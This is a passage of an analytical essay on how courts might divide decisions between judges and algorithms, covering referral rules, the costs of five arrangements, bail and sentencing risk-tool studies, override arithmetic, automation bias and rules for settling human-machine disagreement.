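The program gives the painter an 82% chance of deserving to win and would order payment, so *m* is 18%. The expected loss is 5 × 0.18 = 0.9 if the machine decides and 5 × 0.06 + 1 = 1.3 if a judge does, so the machine decides the case. For a roofer with a 70% chance, the machine's expected loss rises to 1.5, so the case goes to a judge. The dividing line is 74%. It was 80% in the earlier example of automatic orders because that example assumed that hearings always reach the right answer. Allowing for judges' mistakes raises the expected loss from a hearing, which lowers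 the line.

If a wrong decision is instead 20 times as bad as a hearing, the machine's expected loss on the painter's claim is 3.6 and the judge's is 2.2. The painter therefore gets a hearing, even though he, the program and the judges are the same as before.

To apply the rule, developers need to estimate *m* and *h* for each new case. They take past cases for which they know both the right answer and what a human decided, and train a program to recognise the kinds of case in which humans do better. If the software is good at reading invoices and judges are good at reading photographs, the program can learn to send the photographs to the judges, which a fixed cut-off at 80% couldn't do.

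But the rule can't supply *K*, which depends on the court's view of which errors matter. A single number treats a wrong order against the homeowner and a wrong refusal of the painter's claim as equally bad. A court that thought the wrong order was worse would need two weights, and the program would then refer more of the claims it was about to grant. The bail judges disagreed over this kind of number.

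The rule refers cases in which judges do much better than the machine, and these aren't necessarily the hard ones. Suppose two experts contradict each other about the paintwork, and the machine would be wrong 40% of the time and a judge 35%. The gap is only five points, so with *K* at 5 the case stays with the machine, even though its decision would be close to a coin toss.

The problem gets worse where the law leaves the answer open, as Hart thought it sometimes does. The developers have no right answer to train on, so they will probably use what some judge decided. If judges split evenly on whether a painter with a spraying robot owes extra care, any one of them will disagree with the recorded judgment half the time, and the program will estimate *h* at 50%. A machine guessing between two outcomes would do no worse, so the gap is zero and the rule never sends the case to a judge, whatever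 a referral costs. Followed strictly, the rule would keep humans out of the cases that depend most on a value judgment, even though it was designed to bring them in where they are needed. A court could avoid this by treating disagreement among judges as a reason to refer a case, but that would be a different rule with a different justification.

Exceptions cause the opposite difficulty, because the machine's estimate of its own error is low. The painter filed a day late because he was in hospital. If judges have rejected 99 of every 100 late claims, the program will estimate a 1% chance that it is wrong to reject his. That estimate is right for late claims in general, but his is one of the exceptions. Even with a judge who never errs, the rule would refer his claim only if a wrong decision were more than 100 times as bad as a hearing. If errors were weighted that heavily and judges were that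 reliable, every claim with more than a 1% chance of error would go to a hearing, and the machine would be of little use.

Courts have a few ways to find cases that deserve an exception, none of them complete. Random checks are the simplest, but they find few of these cases. If 50 of 10,000 claims deserve an exception and judges look at a random 2%, they hold 200 hearings and can expect to find one of the 50. Software can flag cases unlike those in its training data, but only if the unusual fact was recorded. The most promising way is probably to ask people whether their case is unusual. Germany's tax form has a section for people who want an official to look at their case. A claim form could have a box for anything out of the ordinary, and a language model could sort the answers. The court should instruct the model to search for possible grounds for an exception and leave the ruling to a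 judge. Katz and Zamir's experiments suggest that a model that also made the ruling might reject the claim despite those grounds.

### Cost, discretion and exceptions

A rough calculation for a hypothetical court shows how differently the five arrangements use judges' time. The court gets 1,000 small claims and each takes a judge an hour, so it needs 1,000 hours without any machine. Six hundred of the claims are undisputed. Calculations and predictions take up a quarter of each hour. Reviewing a draft properly takes 20 minutes. One in ten losing parties appeals, and both parties agree to a machine in one case in five.

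| Arrangement | Judges' hours | Who makes the value judgment | How an exception comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| By type of case | 400 | Whoever drew the boundary, and a judge in the other cases | The defendant objects, or the court has sorted the case correctly |
| By question | 750 | The judge | The judge hears the whole case |
| Draft and approval | 333 | The machine, unless the judge changes the draft | The judge spots something odd or missing |
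| Appeal | 100 | The machine, unless the loser appeals | The loser complains |
| Consent | 800 | The machine, for people who chose it | A party sees it coming and refuses |

Dividing by question protects discretion best, because the judge hears about the hospital from the painter and has to decide what to do about it, but it saves only a quarter of her time. The extra time is justified for prison sentences and disputes about children, but not for parking penalties. Dividing those by type, with an easy way to object, would lose little, since few drivers have an excuse and those who do generally know it.

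Appeals require far fewer resources than the other arrangements, but they may rely on the person least able to spot an exception to raise it. The painter knows that he was in hospital, but he may not know that the law lets a judge excuse a late claim, and a printed order rejecting his claim is unlikely to encourage him to ask. Notices could explain this in two plain sentences. Requiring both sides to consent protects people who can foresee that their case is unusual, but most can't. It also saves little time if few pairs of opponents agree.

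If judges spend 20 minutes on each draft, draft and approval looks like the best option in the table, because it saves two-thirds of their time and a judge still reviews every case. At 54 seconds a draft, the same 1,000 claims would take 15 hours, but the homeowner would be better off in a court that let the machine decide and then heard her appeal, because a judge there would spend an hour on the streaks.

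## What happens when human and machine disagree

A judge who reads a program's draft order carefully will sometimes think it is wrong. What should happen next depends on what she disagrees with.

### Disagreements that outcomes can test

Suppose the program treats the marks in the homeowner's photographs as shadows, and the judge thinks they are streaks. A visit to the hallway with a torch could settle this question of fact. If the judge and the program agree about the streaks but disagree about whether the painter took reasonable care, a visit won't help. Somebody needs the authority to decide, and the program's record of accuracy has no bearing on who that should be.

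A bail decision combines a prediction, which events can prove right or wrong, with a value judgment. When a program recommends jail and the judge releases the defendant, she may think he is less dangerous than the program estimates. Or she may accept its estimate of a 12% risk but consider jail a greater harm than the program's designers did. A court could find out which is true by asking her to write down her own estimate before she sees the program's. If she also writes 12%, the disagreement is about values.

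*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates a bail judge's predictive skill from her leniency by comparing her with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. For example, a judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants where the algorithm's usual cut-off would release 80. With a more lenient cut-off, the algorithm would also release 90, and perhaps 18 of those would miss a hearing or commit a new offence. If 18 of the judge's 90 also do so, she predicts as well as the algorithm and is simply more lenient than its usual cut-off. If 24 do, she predicts worse. The comparison doesn't show whether a court should release 80 or 90.

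Mistaken releases show up in the records, but mistaken detentions don't, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The court that Angelova and colleagues studied assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, so they could use the outcomes of defendants whom lenient judges released to help estimate what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have done.

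### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a program decides 1,000 cases with two possible outcomes each and gets 900 right. A judge reviews them all and overrides 80, replacing the program's decision with her own. She corrects an error in 30 of these cases and introduces one in the other 50. The court ends up with 900 + 30 − 50 = 880 right decisions, 20 fewer than if she had accepted all of the program's decisions.

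Overrides of two-way decisions improve accuracy only if more than half of them correct errors, which is hard to achieve when errors are rare. If the program is right 90% of the time, a judge who overrode 80 decisions at random would correct about 8 errors and spoil 72 right answers. The judge in the example corrected 30 errors, nearly four times as many, so she clearly has some ability to spot a bad draft. To break even, she would have to correct 40, five times as many as chance. If the program were right 98% of the time, she would have to do 25 times as well as chance. A competent reviewer can therefore begin to introduce more errors than she corrects simply because the program has improved.

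The sum also treats all errors as equally bad. If the 30 corrections kept harmless people out of jail, and the 50 spoiled decisions released people who then missed a hearing, a court might think the judge did well. If each needless detention counts as twice as bad as a missed hearing, the result is 60 to 50 in her favour. Even where we can tell from outcomes who was right, deciding whether the overrides helped requires a value judgment.

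When people disagree about the right decision, nobody can say that the program got 900 cases right. Its developers could count a decision as right if most judges would have made it. But then a judge who overrides the program because she thinks most judges are too lenient with careless painters is wrong by definition.

### Bail predictions and the aims they leave out

In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published the best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm. They trained the algorithm on pretrial cases and simulated the results of letting it choose whom to release. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain in their March 2026 review, the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. The simulated algorithm could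 cut crime, which mostly meant missed hearings, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime.

The judges tended to err by releasing high-risk people who faced a minor charge and treating low-risk people as dangerous if the current charge was serious. Analysing the same data, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm in place of the judges where they made such mistakes improved decisions. Whether using it for all their decisions was also an improvement depended on assumptions about policy preferences.

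Simulated algorithms of this kind are more elaborate than most tools courts use. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a systematic review of six pretrial tools found scores between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of predictive performance. Given one defendant who will misbehave and one who won't, such a tool gives the first a higher risk score about 64 to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. When a judge disagrees with a tool like this, there is a fair chance the tool is wrong.

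Another objection to studies like Kleinberg's is that judges may have aims that the model omits. This objection has limited force against his study, because those judges could legally consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. It matters much more in sentencing, where judges may also consider what an offender deserves.

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores to identify low-risk nonviolent felony offenders who could avoid prison or jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off. Those who barely qualified for a recommendation against incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores therefore influenced judges, but judges still incarcerated more than half of the offenders who received the recommendation.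 Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age explains some of the disagreement between judges and risk scores. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame. Use of the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Simulations in which judges always followed the scores showed increases of 15 points in that chance and 53% in sentence length, again relative to older defendants. A judge may give a 19-year-old a short sentence knowing that he is likely to reoffend, but a researcher who evaluated the sentence only as a prediction would count it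 as a mistake.

However, judges' other aims don't justify every departure from the scores. Judges were also more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with black defendants who had the same high scores, which nobody could defend as a principle of sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac found that risk assessment increased racial disparities in the courts where it seemed to have the most influence, though they didn't find an increase across the state. If judges don't have to explain their overrides, nobody can tell from a single case whether a judge was lenient because the defendant was young or because the defendant was white.

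In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that if judges had strictly followed the algorithm, there would have been less incarceration but longer sentences for young people. Virginia would have to decide how much extra punishment of young people is acceptable in exchange for imprisoning fewer people overall, however accurate the algorithm's predictions became.

### Judges who override well and badly

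Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so the study is close to a pure test of prediction. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

At the same release rates, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked cases at random.

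The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar records. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug problems and money.

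A court would struggle to let only the better judges override the machine, because most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show who the better ones were. The better judges were similar to the others in politics and years of experience. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but a court could hardly base a judge's powers on her previous job.

Conditions in the city also favoured the algorithm. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, included hardly any questions and almost never had a prosecutor present. A judge who barely talks to the defendant has little chance to learn anything the algorithm doesn't know, so judges who hold proper hearings might override it better. But the war crimes experiment suggests they would also pick up more irrelevant impressions.

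### What happens when judges see the score

A court deciding whether to show judges a score needs to know what they do with it. The most rigorous evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, by a group that includes Kosuke Imai. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses the trial, in which chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation of a pretrial risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, before deciding whether to require cash bail. The tool recommended either cash bail or release without payment.

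Random assignment also helps with the problem of unobserved outcomes. If 200 defendants are split at random into two groups of 100, about the same number in each group would offend if released. Suppose a judge sees scores for only one group and jails 25 people from each. Of those released, 15 offend in the group without scores and 12 in the group with scores. With scores, then, the judge jailed about three more potential offenders and three fewer harmless people. Counting both offenders released and harmless people jailed, the judge made about six fewer mistakes. Researchers can work this out without knowing how many of the 25 people jailed in each group would have offended.

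Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing a judge the tool's recommendation changed some decisions but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge did not see it, and in 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge did. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it.

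An observer who saw only the second figure might think the judge deferred heavily to the tool, but she would have agreed with it in about 70% of cases anyway.

The tool alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended. A large language model alone also did worse than the judge. These results seem to contradict those from the mid-Atlantic city, but the studies tested different tools in different ways. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's leniency, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool with its actual cut-off. A harsh cut-off can make a tool look like a poor predictor when its designers were just less concerned than the judge about needless detention.

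Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An earlier review of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In a laboratory experiment, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Judges often override the tools, and the reviewers found little sign that judges rely on them too heavily. Most of this research comes from the United States and concerns simple scores. A judge may find it harder to disagree with a language model's well-written draft than with a number from one to six.

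Judges' incentives can matter more than the machine's prediction. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that Kentucky bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others, and that adding a recommendation changed decisions even where the prediction stayed the same. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a recommendation for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. The recommendation probably made a mistake less damaging to the judge, who could point to it if the defendant then committed a crime.

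Elections can make judges less willing to override a recommendation to detain, even though their formal right to do so stays the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow such recommendations just before the vote. Afterwards their decisions returned to normal, and misconduct by defendants had hardly changed. A judge who overrides a recommendation to detain risks bad publicity, but one who follows it will almost never learn that the defendant was harmless.

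### When reviewers accept a wrong answer

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's bad advice and to miss a problem the machine failed to flag. The second mistake is harder to see in court records, because the judge and the machine never disagreed. If the program's draft doesn't mention that the painter was in hospital, the judge may never think to ask why he filed late.

The strength of automation bias depends on the person and the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. But the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four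 that reported none. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their normal work.

Judges' expertise is reassuring, but many courts give them so little time that effort becomes a problem again. In an August 2026 lecture, Vos said that if a judge receives 1,000 machine-made decisions, economic and time pressures will "inevitably" lead her to approve them, according to Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge*. The bail studies don't refute him, because their judges saw a short report with a score and could disagree in a moment, whereas a judge who rejects a complete draft judgment has to write another one.

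Human review can be hurried even without AI. The main trial court in Los Angeles routes up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases to staff each year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a court attorney has about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average around 55 pages. The researchers' own assistants took 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, 30,000 cases would take about 7,050 hours instead of 2,000. In an audit of 188 cases where the court had granted judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented it, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

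Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that checks each requirement and links its recommendation to highlighted passages in the file so that users can easily check it. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than those without it. The researchers cite earlier studies in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong answers, while explanations that helped them verify the evidence reduced that reliance.

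So good design can make human review worthwhile, at least for questions like whether a creditor sued within four years of the last payment. A judge can use a citation to find the photograph of the hallway, but she still has to decide for herself whether the streaks in it amount to a lack of reasonable care.

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that most evidence suggests people can't reliably protect others against an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility, although policies assume they can. In his view, these policies also create a false sense of security about adopting algorithms and reduce the pressure on the vendors and policymakers responsible for them. A ministry can blame a judge for signing a wrong order, even if the ministry gave her 54 seconds to read it.

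Green's argument is compatible with the finding that judges routinely override risk scores, because frequent overrides are not the same as good oversight. A judge who overrides at random doesn't protect anyone from the machine's mistakes. His second point holds however independent judges are, because an official who buys a bad program should answer for buying it. Still, a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms goes too far, since 10% of judges outperformed one and the law students worked better with an assistant they could check.

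### Losing the skill to disagree

Reviewers may also get worse at checking over time. Lord Sales, who worries about judges losing their critical faculties, pointed out that courts could insist on human checks while removing the training that teaches people to check. Hilborne reports him as saying that lawyers learn by reading 50 cases and gradually sensing which ones matter, or by drafting a note that somebody more experienced criticises in detail.

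In the example of 1,000 cases, the judge overrode the program 80 times and corrected 30 errors. If years of approving drafts left her correcting only 15 errors with the same number of overrides, the number of correct decisions would drop from 880 to 850. More probably, she would also stop overriding. The number would then rise towards 900, and a manager could take this as proof that the court no longer needed her. But nobody would be left to notice if the program started to make a new kind of mistake.

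Sales proposes reserving parts of legal training for research, analysis and drafting without AI. He expects that courts and firms may need fewer lawyers but will have to invest more in the small group who supervise the machines. This is sensible, but it would make supervision expensive when AI was supposed to make justice cheaper. The supervisors would also influence how every program weighs values, which would give this small group more power over value judgments than the many judges they replaced had.

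### Four ways to settle the conflict

When a judge and a program still disagree after a proper look at the case, a court needs a rule for which answer counts. The judge's answer could prevail, the program's could prevail unless the judge gives reasons, or a second person could decide. The court could also let the judge's decision stand and leave the losing party to appeal.

The earlier example gives a rough idea of how these rules affect accuracy. Assume the judge can give acceptable reasons for 25 of her 30 good overrides and 20 of the 50 bad ones. A second judge upholds 24 of the good overrides and 20 of the bad ones. A quarter of the people who wrongly lost their cases win on appeal, and the appeal court makes no mistakes.

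| Rule | Calculation | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The human prevails | 900 + 30 − 50 | 880 |
| The machine prevails unless the human gives reasons | 900 + 25 − 20 | 905 |
| A second human decides | 900 + 24 − 20 | 904 |
| The judge's decision stands, with an appeal | 880 + (120 ÷ 4) | 910 |

Other assumptions would change the order, so the totals matter less than where the errors come from. Under the rule that the human prevails, 120 decisions are wrong, and in 70 of them the judge and the program agreed on the wrong answer. A duty to give reasons and a second judge apply only when the two disagree, so neither can correct those 70. Only an appeal can, if the person who lost realises that something went wrong.

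A second judge would add little work if she reviewed only the 80 disputed cases, but she may not be independent of the program. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examined immigration detention after the authorities' risk tool stopped recommending release. Officers overrode the tool's recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and their supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone, which reinforced the tool's recommendations. A court could reduce this danger by giving the second judge both answers without revealing which one came from the program.

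All these totals make sense only if there is a right answer. When the disagreement is about values, the rule has to settle who has authority, and that authority should depend on where the program's values came from. If a legislature has fixed a penalty and the program merely applies it, a judge who overrides the program is disagreeing with the legislature. The law may allow that, as American law has since *Booker*, but the use of a machine to apply the penalty doesn't strengthen the judge's claim to override it. If a court manager chose the 80% cut-off because hearings were expensive, nobody with democratic authority has made the value judgment, and the judge should prevail.

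Letting the machine prevail unless the judge gives reasons works better for predictions than for values, because it would make the developers' view of reasonable care the legal default, even if nobody had voted for it or explained it. When the disagreement is about values, bringing in a second judge helps more, since the outcome no longer depends on one person's unusual opinions, but two judges can share a prejudice. An appeal also lets a higher court settle the question for everyone. If judges keep overriding the program to let people who were in hospital file late, an appeal court can decide whether they may, and the developers can change the program to match.

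Courts can also combine the rules. In a bail case, a court could require a judge to give reasons for rejecting the program's risk estimate of 12%, but leave her free to decide whether a 12% risk justifies jail. This works only if she reports her risk estimate separately from her judgment about how much risk is acceptable. A judge who wants to release a sympathetic defendant may prefer to say that his risk is 4% rather than that a 12% risk is acceptable, because disagreeing with a prediction sounds more respectable.

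### When judges have to explain a departure

A duty to give reasons seems mild, because the judge can still decide as she likes. Chinese judges keep a similar freedom under the Supreme People's Court's December 2022 opinion, which encourages software that warns when a judgment is out of line with similar cases.

If a judge is about to give one offender nine months when most people who did the same thing got three, she may have misread the file or have an unusual dislike of him. Such a warning lets her check before she signs, and it does the offender no harm. Warnings could also reduce the kind of inconsistency that researchers found among Harris County's magistrates.

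But software can compare cases only on the features that somebody recorded. The two Texan men charged with family assault looked alike in the data, although one was far more violent. A judge who treated them differently for that reason would still get a warning.

Warnings can also shrink the range of acceptable sentences without anyone deciding to shrink it. Suppose that sentences for an offence are spread evenly between 2 and 12 months, and the software flags the lightest 10% and the heaviest 10%, which are those below 3 months or above 11. If judges avoid warnings by staying within those limits, the next year's sentences will run from 3 to 11 months, and the software will flag anything below 3.8 or above 10.2. After five years, sentences would run from about 5.4 to 8.6 months, a range of a little over three months instead of ten, even though neither the offence nor the law had changed.

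The court could avoid this by comparing new sentences with a fixed set of old ones, but the software would make it harder for sentences to reflect changes in social values, as a program trained on old judgments does. Or the court could have a panel of judges set the limits and reconsider them every few years, which would at least make somebody responsible for them.

How much a warning restricts a judge also depends on who sees it. If only she does, it works like a note from a colleague. If it goes to superiors who decide on her promotion, she may follow the usual result even when she thinks it unjust. Stevenson and Doleac thought that risk assessment was unlikely to bring about reform unless judges were meaningfully penalised for deviating from its recommendations. Warnings that affect careers would do this, but they would penalise both the leniency that a 19-year-old deserves and the leniency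 that judges give to white defendants.

Even when no superior is watching, a duty to explain only departures makes it quicker to agree with the program than to depart from it. If a judge can approve a draft in two minutes but needs 30 to justify a departure, and has 20 cases to finish before lunch, she will depart only when she feels strongly. The judge in the example of 1,000 cases might then give up 25 of her 30 good overrides along with 45 of the bad ones. The remaining five of each would cancel out, leaving the court no more accurate than the program alone.

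A court could make the burden more equal by requiring a sentence or two of reasons whichever way the judge decides. It could also ask for full reasons in a random sample of cases in which she agreed with the program, so that approving everything would no longer be the easiest option. Both measures would take time, but they would reveal some of the 70 shared errors. A good written reason can also help in later cases. If one judge explains why the painter's hospital stay justifies a late claim, other judges can follow her, an appeal court can correct her, and the next late claimant who was in hospital can cite her reasons.
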